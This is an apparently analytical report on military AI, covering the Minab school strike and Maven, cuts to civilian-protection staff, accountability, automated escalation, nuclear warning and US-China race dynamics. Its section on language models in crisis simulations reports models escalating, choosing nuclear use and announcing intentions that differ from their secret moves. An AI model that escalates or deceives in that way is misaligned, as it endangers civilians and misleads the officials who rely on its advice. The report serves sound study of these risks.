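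According to people who worked on the inquiry, it found that overreliance on AI was one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence, a rushed schedule and cuts to civilian-protection staff. No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school without human involvement.

A slower process might have missed the error too. The analyst's note had no effect for years, and in August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after the military misidentified its target. But the school had its own website, and staff who spent hours on a target list would have had more chances to look for one. Since the school strike, Palantir has built a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg it has already caught some inconsistencies.

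The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran judged the strike by the law of war's duty to take precautions, which is the same whatever software an attacker uses. It found that US forces had not taken every practical step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said Iran was the only party in the conflict to have committed war crimes.

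### Cuts to the civilian-harm program

The Pentagon once employed people to provide the independent check that the school did not get. Under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, it hired specialists who mapped the civilians around a target and suggested less dangerous ways to strike it. They also watched who went in and out of a building, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman, 2026). Doing that at a working school would presumably have been enough to show that it was one.

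The Pentagon had more than 150 of these specialists before the cuts and about two dozen afterwards, by Bowman's count. Bloomberg's sources said fewer than 20 remained and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of the specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials blamed the cuts and a separate decision to keep the group out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and the officials were not sure one would have raised questions about the site. But other current and former officials said the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

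The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reviewed the program in May and found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly met seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly met the other four, despite slow hiring and poor guidance from the steering committee. Two senior officials proposed major changes that February. Defense Secretary Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department began dismantling the program anyway. The data platform lost its funding, though it had been on track for first use in October 2025. The steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the staff left or moved to other jobs.

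The inspector general warned that, as a result, the Pentagon may not be following a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires it to have. Military officials also told the reviewers that the cuts increase the risk to US personnel and missions. The Pentagon's policy chief partly agreed with the findings but rejected the recommendation to write a plan for complying with the law.

Congress separately requires the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for research and training. The center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The center has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm. The assistant might help the remaining staff get through a backlog, but they would have to check its output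 carefully, because these assessments are one of the few ways to discover that targeting software made a mistake.

Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army leaders in May that they were breaking the law. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll answered that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and that some of the disruption came from reorganization, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). That explanation is harder to accept because the Pentagon had asked Congress a year earlier to repeal the law that requires the center. ProPublica found that senior commanders had unanimously opposed the cuts when Hegseth polled them. By the end of August 2026, officials had proposed returning to about 70 specialists, but Hegseth had not approved the proposal.

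The loss of the data platform makes it harder to learn from mistakes. In May the commander of the Iran campaign said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon reports civilian casualties to Congress every year, and for 2025 it acknowledged 153 deaths, not counting people killed in strikes on boats (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). The law does not require the Pentagon to say whether AI contributed to any of these deaths. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed such a requirement at the September hearing.

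### Who answers for a mistaken strike

In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons create what is now called a responsibility gap. He held that a just war requires someone who can fairly be blamed for a wrongful death, and he considered three candidates. The programmers could not predict every choice the machine would make, and they may have warned its users about that. The commander did not select the target and could not control the selection. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use weapons if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

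The usual reply is that the commander remains responsible. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that it sometimes picks the wrong target has chosen to impose that risk on others, much like an officer who fires artillery that sometimes lands off target. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it unfair to blame officers for decisions they did not control. The reply is stronger when the commander has limited where and when the weapon can attack and knows how often it fails, because he cannot know what risk he is accepting if nobody has measured the failure rate.

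Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets. With target-recommendation software, a person always approves the strike, but that person may take the blame without having had real control. A junior officer with twenty seconds per target could have to answer for a list that software and senior commanders produced.

It is hard to blame any single person for the Minab strike. Officials told Bloomberg that it resulted from an accumulation of small decisions. Those involved include whoever failed to update the database, the staff who trusted Maven, the planners who set the pace and the leaders who cut the protection teams. Criminal law may not apply to any of them, since it mostly punishes individuals who meant to do harm or knowingly took an unjustified risk. Large organizations had this problem long before AI, but Maven complicates it by adding a supplier. Two people familiar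 with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract says.

A commander can remain legally answerable for an attack, but that means little in practice if the inquiry into it stays secret and nobody publicly accepts responsibility.

### The case for AI-supported targeting

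Militaries want this software because they can find and strike more targets with fewer people. Before 2026, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000, according to Kahn and colleagues. Speed can also save American lives. US planners wanted to paralyze Iran's military before it could respond, because a missile launcher destroyed on the first day can't be fired later. Hegseth told senators that AI gives the United States an advantage in "targeting cycles" and that "we absolutely have to stay ahead," according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

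The software could also make strikes more accurate. Feldstein told the September hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, the kind of check that might have saved the school. People also make terrible mistakes when they ignore correct information from a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

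Nobody has shown publicly that Maven made US strikes in Iran more accurate. Bowman's sources described scores of incidents that deserve at least an initial review, out of some 17,000 US and Israeli strikes. Many of those incidents involve Israeli strikes, however, and no one has published the results of such reviews. Even if accuracy improved, civilians could be worse off if the improvement came with many more attacks. If software lets a force strike five times as many targets, the share of mistaken strikes has to fall by 80% to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same.

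The argument from speed is also much stronger for mobile targets than for fixed ones. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes. The school in Minab was a fixed building that had been visibly separate from the base for years, and planners could have checked it at any time before the campaign began. A military could review fixed targets slowly in advance and save fast approval for targets that move or are about to fire. The schedule for the opening attack on Iran left less time for slow review because planners had to finalize a long list of targets quickly.

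## Escalation at machine speed and nuclear weapons

A mistaken strike can start a battle between two armed rivals. The danger grows if both sides have weapons that return fire without waiting for a person, because the fighting could spread before anyone in charge hears of it. Automated forces could produce two kinds of escalation at once. Strategists call escalation accidental when it begins with something nobody meant to do, and inadvertent when one side acts on purpose but doesn't realize how threatening the other side will find the action.

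### From one error to a battle

Imagine American and Chinese drones and uncrewed boats shadowing each other near a disputed reef.

1. A Chinese drone loses its radio link and turns for home on a path that takes it straight towards an American boat.
2. The boat's software labels the drone an attacker, and its firing rule allows it to shoot in self-defense.
3. Chinese boats nearby detect the shot. Their rule allows them to fire on anything that attacks a Chinese craft, and they sink the American boat.
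4. The American craft share sensor data, so the others now have a confirmed attacker and join in.
5. Officers ashore get their first reports after several exchanges. American records begin with a drone attack and Chinese records with an American shot, so each government has evidence that the other started it.

Apart from one wrong label, every weapon here worked as designed. The problem comes from how the two navies' firing rules interact, and neither navy will show its rules to the other, so American testers who examined only their own boat could miss it.

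Whether the exchange dies out depends on r, the average number of further attacks each attack provokes. If r is below 1, a single mistaken shot leads on average to 1/(1 − r) attacks in total, which is two if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1.5, the tenth round of replies alone consists of about 58 attacks. At ten seconds a round, ten rounds take less than two minutes.

Firing rules can lower r. A ship's gun that shoots only at incoming missiles doesn't give the other side a new attack to respond to. If one side's weapons always wait for a person's approval before firing back, the automatic exchange stops there, whatever rules the other side uses. But the side that waits may lose boats if the attack is real, and naval commanders have long believed that the fleet that strikes first has a decisive advantage.

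No battle is publicly known to have started this way. The example also depends on both sides returning fire automatically, so it is a forecast about forces the two countries are still building.

### The flash crash of 2010

Writers on military AI call this danger a "flash war", a term that appears in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. The term comes from the flash crash in the US stock market on 6 May 2010. According to the two federal regulators that investigated, one firm used a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss that afternoon.

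An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Exchanges later canceled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

No authority above rival militaries can halt both sides the way a stock exchange can halt trading, and the sinking of a ship cannot be undone. Either navy can pause its own weapons, but doing so alone while under fire is dangerous. The AI-incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 may help officials talk, but it cannot stop a weapon.

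The comparison overstates the danger in one respect. During the crash, many trading programs shut themselves down when prices moved abnormally, and the loss of buyers made the fall worse. A weapon that stops firing when it detects abnormal conditions would tend to calm a battle, so a military could get some of the benefit of the exchange's pause by building a similar pause into its own weapons.

### What people do in wargames

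No such battle has happened, so researchers have used wargames. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran one with AI and autonomous forces for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory report by RAND, a US research institute. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how autonomous their weapons were. If real commanders did the same, they would remove human approval just as a crisis became most dangerous. A single wargame can show that these paths to escalation are plausible, but it is very weak evidence of how likely they are.

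A later game, by the Center for a New American Security and Stanford's Hoover Institution, simulated a crisis in the South China Sea between large uncrewed American and Chinese forces. The experts who played it concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed craft even if China refuses, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Existing rules fit these craft badly, and some require lookouts, which a boat without a crew cannot have. Tom Shugart, the former submarine commander who convened the game, argued that the United States would give up little, since it would probably program its craft to behave safely anyway. Predictable behavior by one side should prevent some collisions, though it offers less protection against a rival that wants a conflict.

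In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used a much larger group of 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. Each team advised a US president whose aircraft carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether they told teams that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained. By the second move, the president had used the weapon, and a misfire had caused casualties among the militia.

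Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on what the teams chose, though with only 48 teams, the study could have missed a moderate effect. If the result holds, it is worrying, because a less accurate weapon ought to get stricter rules. The teams did respond to whether China wanted to escalate. By the researchers' classification of the options, 94% of the teams that had acted aggressively in the first move did so again after the misfire. Of the teams that had first taken calming steps, 65% acted aggressively after the misfire, even though their own side had caused the accident.

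### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Uncrewed weapons could also make crises safer, because a government that loses a drone does not have to respond to the death or capture of its crew. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the American crew for 11 days, and the collision became a major diplomatic crisis. When Russian jets forced an American MQ-9 drone into the Black Sea in 2023, the United States protested but did not retaliate militarily.

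The clearest case is from June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off retaliatory strikes about ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that they might kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In experimental wargames published in 2022, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg also found that national security professionals responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to that of a crewed aircraft.

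This is good evidence that leaders can accept the loss of a machine without escalating. But in all of these cases people chose the response and had time to think about it, and automatic return fire would remove both the choice and the time. The cases also involve a country losing its own drone. A drone that mistakenly kills the other side's sailors creates a different crisis, closer to the misfire in the Lamparth game. Because losing a drone matters less than losing a crew, both sides may also take more risks with their drones and so have more incidents. RAND's players found that crewed forces may deter better, possibly because an attacker knows that killing a crew will bring a stronger response.

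### Language models in simulated crises

Other experiments test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the role of national leaders or their advisers. The results are relevant to the advice officials might get during a crisis. They reveal little about the exchange near the reef, because these models do not fire a ship's guns.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation using models that are now several generations old. In each run, eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. Escalation often came in sudden jumps, and all the models tended to build up their militaries. In the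 scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26.

Nuclear use was rare for most of the models, however. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, and nuclear use made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The figure was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The study had no human players for comparison.

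Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan game to three OpenAI models as well as to human experts, which allowed a comparison. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 came similarly close on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. The models simulated whole teams, whose members rarely disagreed. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the results. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. Protecting American lives ranked higher on that list, which may explain the result.

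In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reported much more nuclear use by newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, each player announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, a category that includes threats.

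Payne's game also included accidents. Any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the player intended, and the opponent saw only the result. Over ten such actions, the chance of at least one accident is between 40% and 80%. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. This shows how an error could push a crisis past what either side wanted, but Payne set the accident rate himself and nobody knows the real rate.

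Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline.

The 95% figure probably reflects the rules as well as the models. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made concessions was likely to lose. Payne also told the players that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk.

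League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game about a border dispute between two nuclear states and got a different result from Payne's. Their AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The players avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran each version only a few times. They say they can't tell whether the difference came from letting the players set their own goals or from letting them write their own moves.

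A model's play is weak evidence about a system that a military would deploy, and more runs of the same model would not fix this. Newer models have already replaced the ones Payne tested. A deployed system would have different instructions and data, and officers could reject its advice. Whether a model answers at all also depends on the framing. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused when researchers asked them directly about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine made a choice when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

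The experiments can still inform how such systems are tested. If goals and deadlines change a model's advice this much, its good behavior in a calm, open-ended test is poor evidence of how it will behave in a crisis. League and Dawson's explanation is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a real military staff would give its software an objective and quite possibly a deadline.

### Nuclear warning and the decision to launch

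Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was monitoring computers that searched satellite data for American missile launches. A siren sounded and the word "Launch" appeared on his screen, according to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2018). The computers then reported five missiles. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

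Petrov had independent reasons to doubt the software. It is uncertain how close the world came to war that night, because he did not control any missiles and his superiors might also have waited for the radar.

Better software might have recognized the reflections. AI could also analyze warning data faster, giving a president more of the roughly 30 minutes a missile takes to fly between Russia and the United States. But every warning of a nuclear attack on either country so far has been false. Real attacks are so unlikely that nearly all alarms from even an excellent detector would be false, and developers have no recordings of a real attack to use for training or testing.

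On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. The statement has no means of verification and covers only one step in a longer process.

| Step | What AI could do | Does the 2024 statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find a possible launch in satellite data | No |
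| Assess | Estimate whether it is an attack | No |
| Advise | Draw up and rank responses | No |
| Decide | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Carry out | Pass on the order or steer the weapon | Unclear |

US policy goes somewhat further. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the NDAA for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a nuclear launch requires deliberate human action. Neither is a criminal prohibition, and a president can replace a posture review without Congress's approval, which is one reason some members want a statutory ban on launches by AI.

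Even a ban on launches by AI would still allow its use in the first three steps. A president could personally make the final decision but base it on a false warning and a list of options ranked by software. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes this danger, in which commanders order strikes on the advice of AI assistants that have received wrong information.

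Another RAND paper describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometers an hour and evade defenses by itself. At that speed, a 6,000-kilometer crossing would take two and a half days. Communicating with an underwater vehicle is difficult, so a leader who launched it might be unable to call it back after a ceasefire.

AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if it has no role in nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect will depend fundamentally on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country has a reason to fire early in a crisis if AI helps a rival find its hidden missile launchers, or if it merely believes that AI can.

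Ordinary target-recommendation software could create that fear by accident. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, software might rank a DF-26 launcher highly because it threatens American ships, and an officer might approve the strike as a conventional attack on a conventional weapon. Chinese leaders could see it as the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. The 2024 statement would not apply, because neither side would have decided to use a nuclear weapon.

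## What competition with China and Russia does to restraint

Requiring human approval before weapons fire could stop an accidental battle from spreading, but a government that adopts this rule alone may lose a battle that its rival starts deliberately. US officials cite this risk as a main reason for moving faster. How far it justifies lighter review depends on what rivals are doing, how they would respond to American restraint, and how long review takes.

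### The case for speed

In some kinds of missile defense, nobody has time to approve each shot. Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, includes interceptors based in space. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that one could "hopefully" hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it releases decoys, according to The Cipher Brief. If satellites took 30 seconds to detect the launch and the interceptor took 50 to reach the missile, a person would have ten seconds to decide. Few civilians would be near the target, but firing at a satellite launch mistaken for an attack could start a crisis.

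Drones raise a similar problem when an enemy jams their radio links, and staffing is a problem too. If each drone needs its own pilot, flying 5,000 at once requires 5,000 pilots and 5,000 working links. If one person can supervise 50 drones that find their own targets, 100 people are enough, and drones that lose contact can continue their mission.

These numbers matter most in a war over Taiwan, which China would fight near its own coast while American forces crossed the Pacific. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, who said in 2023 that cheap drones would help overcome China's advantage in "more ships, more missiles, more forces". Spreading firepower over many cheap craft gives the enemy more targets to find and destroy. It can also make defense far more expensive than attack. If a drone costs $100,000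 and the missile that shoots it down costs $2 million, an attacker who spends $100 million on 1,000 drones can force the defender to spend $2 billion.

Cheap drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But people have steered most of those drones, so the figure is much better evidence for buying drones than for letting them choose targets. Distances in the Pacific are also far greater than in Ukraine, and the Congressional Research Service questioned whether the drones the Pentagon had selected could fly far enough or cope with the weather.

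American troops have certainly died because procurement was slow. Hicks and Sherman report in *Move Fast and Scale* that casualties among US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan were about 75% lower in mine-resistant trucks than in Humvees. Defense Secretary Robert Gates recalled that no senior official supported him when he proposed a crash program to buy thousands of these trucks. The comparison with autonomous weapons has limits, because a truck doesn't select targets and the program used proven technology. Still, anyone who proposes a new review has to account for the soldiers who would go without a useful weapon while it lasts.

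Supporters of moving quickly also hope to prevent a war over Taiwan. If a large drone fleet persuades Chinese leaders that an invasion would fail, it could save far more people than faulty drones would kill. And if China fields autonomous weapons whatever the United States does, American restraint would leave civilians exposed to those weapons and make American forces more likely to lose.

### What China and Russia have built and promised

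Much of the public evidence about China concerns hardware. A state-owned Chinese company flew a swarm of 119 drones in 2017, and at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025 the army displayed uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. Observers cannot tell from a parade whether a drone's software selects its own targets, or whether it works at all. China's industrial strength is easier to confirm. Hicks and Sherman write that the Chinese company DJI had "all but cornered" the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts, which left the US military trying to avoid a supply chain that China dominated.

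Chinese doctrine supports military AI in general terms. The government's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and Chinese military writers have discussed it at length. That shows intent to use AI widely, but it doesn't establish that commanders plan to let weapons choose targets without approval.

China's stated limits are weaker than they first appear. In 2018 its diplomats said they would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. The position paper they submitted that year listed five characteristics of such a weapon, including that nobody could stop it once it started, that it would kill indiscriminately, and that it would learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any military would want such a weapon. A drone that searches for tanks and has an off switch would fall outside the definition,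 so China could honor such a ban and still field most of the weapons that worry American planners.

In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. He was citing advertising, which is weak evidence of how the Chinese army uses its own drones. Michael told senators in May 2026 that Chinese companies were cheaply copying American AI models and removing their safeguards. He also put the American lead in AI at six to 12 months. If he is right, the United States could lose its lead, but it may also have time for some careful testing. His estimate is about AI models, however, so it is weak evidence of which country has the better drones.

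The evidence about Russia is stronger because Ukrainians can examine the wreckage of the drones it uses in Ukraine. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in 2025 that the V2U drone carried a computer that let it search for and select targets by itself. Investigators can confirm from the wreckage that a drone had a camera and a processor, but not how often Russian operators let the software choose targets. Ukraine also has a reason to stress the threat when it asks allies for help.

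Russian diplomats accept in principle that people should keep control of weapons, but insist that each state may decide how, and they oppose a new treaty. So neither China nor Russia has made a promise that would stop it from fielding autonomous weapons, or one that outsiders could check. The United States shouldn't count on either to hold back out of principle. This doesn't settle whether they are ahead or whether they would hold back as part of a bargain.

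### The race as a game

Game theory can show when a bargain might hold. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to hold back weapons until they pass thorough tests (restraint) or to field them as soon as possible (racing). Higher scores are better, and the American score comes first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

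The United States and China face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If China shows restraint, the United States scores 5 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If China races, the United States scores 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Racing scores higher in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had shown restraint. This can happen even if neither side is aggressive or foolish.

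Now suppose that hastily fielded weapons often fail, hit friendly forces or cause crises, so that racing alone is worth only 2. A country now does better by restraining if it expects its rival to restrain, but still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race. If the rival restrains with probability p, restraint has an expected score of 3p, while racing has an expected score of 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is better when 3p > p + 1, which means p > 1/2.

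More generally, if racing alone is worth T, and T is below 3, restraint is the better choice when p is greater than 1/(4 − T).

| Value of racing alone (T) | Restraint pays if the rival's chance of restraining is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 67% |
| 3 or more | Never |

Unreliable weapons therefore encourage restraint, but only among leaders who know they are unreliable. If a government has cut its testing staff and hears mainly from manufacturers, it may believe that T is 5 when it is 2, and race when restraint would have served it better. Restraint that depends only on the weapons being unreliable may not last, because engineers will improve them, which raises T and strengthens the temptation to race.

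Verification, or checking whether a rival keeps an agreement, helps in a different way. When T is 2, each side wants to show restraint if the other does, so an inspector's report that China is showing restraint can be enough for the United States to do the same. When T is 5, the United States learns from the same report only that it can gain by cheating, so verification helps only if cheating brings a response.

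Suppose each side has a probability q of discovering the other's cheating early enough to join the race, which leaves both with a payoff of 1. Cheating against a rival who would otherwise restrain is then worth 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint when q is above one half. But the rival may also race from the start. If q is 60%, restraint is the better choice when a government thinks the chance that its rival will start with restraint is above 50%. If q is 75%, a chance above 20% is enough. Inspection can be imperfect as long as it detects cheating before the cheater's lead becomes decisive. Drones make such early detection difficult, since a software update might remove a fleet's need to wait for approval.

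These scores are invented, and the model leaves out much. Real governments choose repeatedly, so they have more chances to punish a breach. They contain rival services and agencies, and they buy from companies with their own interests. Russia may race even if China and the United States agree not to. The scores include civilians killed by faulty weapons only if a government decides to count them.

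The 0 for restraining alone may be the least realistic number, and much of the argument over oversight is about what it should be. A 0 would suit a country that gave up autonomous weapons while its enemy built them, but most proposals for US oversight would let the Pentagon field weapons after testing them. If testing caused little delay and kept out drones that fail in combat, restraining alone might be worth 1.5. With T at 2, the United States would then do better by restraining itself, whatever China did. With T at 5, it would still want to race against a restrained rival, but no longer against one that was already racing.

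### When more information makes a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows the team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

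To each team, a disaster is worth 0, its own safe victory is worth 1, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

In a simple model of a race, two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d. Each team chooses a safety level, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. If the leader chooses s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − d. Overtaking is then worth almost s − d to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower will try to overtake if s is greater than d/e, so the leader must keep its safety level no higher than d/e to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving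 the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4. A bigger lead also allows more caution, which gives some support to people who want the United States to stay well ahead.

The paper's surprising result is that information can increase the danger. Suppose each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is complete. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both skills, the average lead is one third, so the average safety level falls to one third and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Teams that discover they are nearly equal in skill have a reason to cut almost all their safety work.

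This seems to contradict the earlier result that verification helps, but the two results involve different information. Knowing that a rival is testing its weapons properly can make restraint safer, while knowing that the rival is close behind can make restraint feel dangerous. Ideally, an inspector would confirm that the testing is proper without revealing how close the rival is, but detailed test records would tend to reveal both.

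The model fits drones less well than the transformative AI it describes. In the model, the race ends once and has one winner, whereas a country that falls behind in drones one year can catch up the next. A close race could still lead to careless work, particularly if commanders expect a war soon.

### The missile gap

A government can also race against a rival it has badly misjudged. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about his factories. American spy planes had photographed only parts of the country, so nobody could prove the missiles weren't there. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

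Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead. In September 1961 US intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number of operational ones was probably about four. The United States continued its missile program anyway and eventually put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. Many historians think the American lead was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

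US intelligence has also underestimated rivals. In 1949 it considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The missile gap therefore shows how much can depend on a poor estimate, not that warnings about China are exaggerated. Missile silos were also easier to count than autonomous drones, because a drone's autonomy depends on its software.

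China may now be misjudging the United States. When Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, she deliberately publicized the goal and kept the details secret. Chinese state television responded within days with a program about a Pentagon plan "against China", and a year later called the initiative a conspiracy. Other Chinese commentators dismissed it as a fantasy. A Chinese planner who believed the announcement would have expected thousands of American drones by August 2025, when US forces probably had hundreds. The secrecy may have helped deter China, but it could also have given Chinese leaders a reason to build more drones.

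### What Replicator delivered

Replicator is a useful test of how quickly the Pentagon can move, because the department's top leaders supported it. Hicks announced it in August 2023 and budgeted about $1 billion over two years. The Pentagon has confirmed that its systems include the Switchblade 600 and a version of the Altius. Some others were for surveillance, so Replicator's total is not a count of autonomous weapons.

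The Congressional Research Service cites a former official who said the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025. T.S. Allen, who had run Replicator-1, described it as on track when he left a few months before the deadline, with hundreds of drones delivered and thousands more on contract (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Hicks and Sherman say they don't know whether the Pentagon met the goal on time.

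The obstacles Hicks and Sherman describe mostly involve money and paperwork. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Agreeing on what commanders needed and choosing systems to meet the need would normally have taken one to two years, because each office waited for the one before it. Replicator's staff did it in about three months by getting the offices on a secure call together. They also lost time because the Pentagon's innovation unit had no authority to classify information. Hicks and Sherman don't mention any delay caused by weapons review. They were writing about their own program and may have described it too favorably, but they had no obvious reason to hide such a delay.

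### The 2026 push for speed

The Trump administration has made speed an official goal. In January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that uses "Speed Wins" in its headings. Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not do quite what its users intend. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts the document as the third such strategy in four years.

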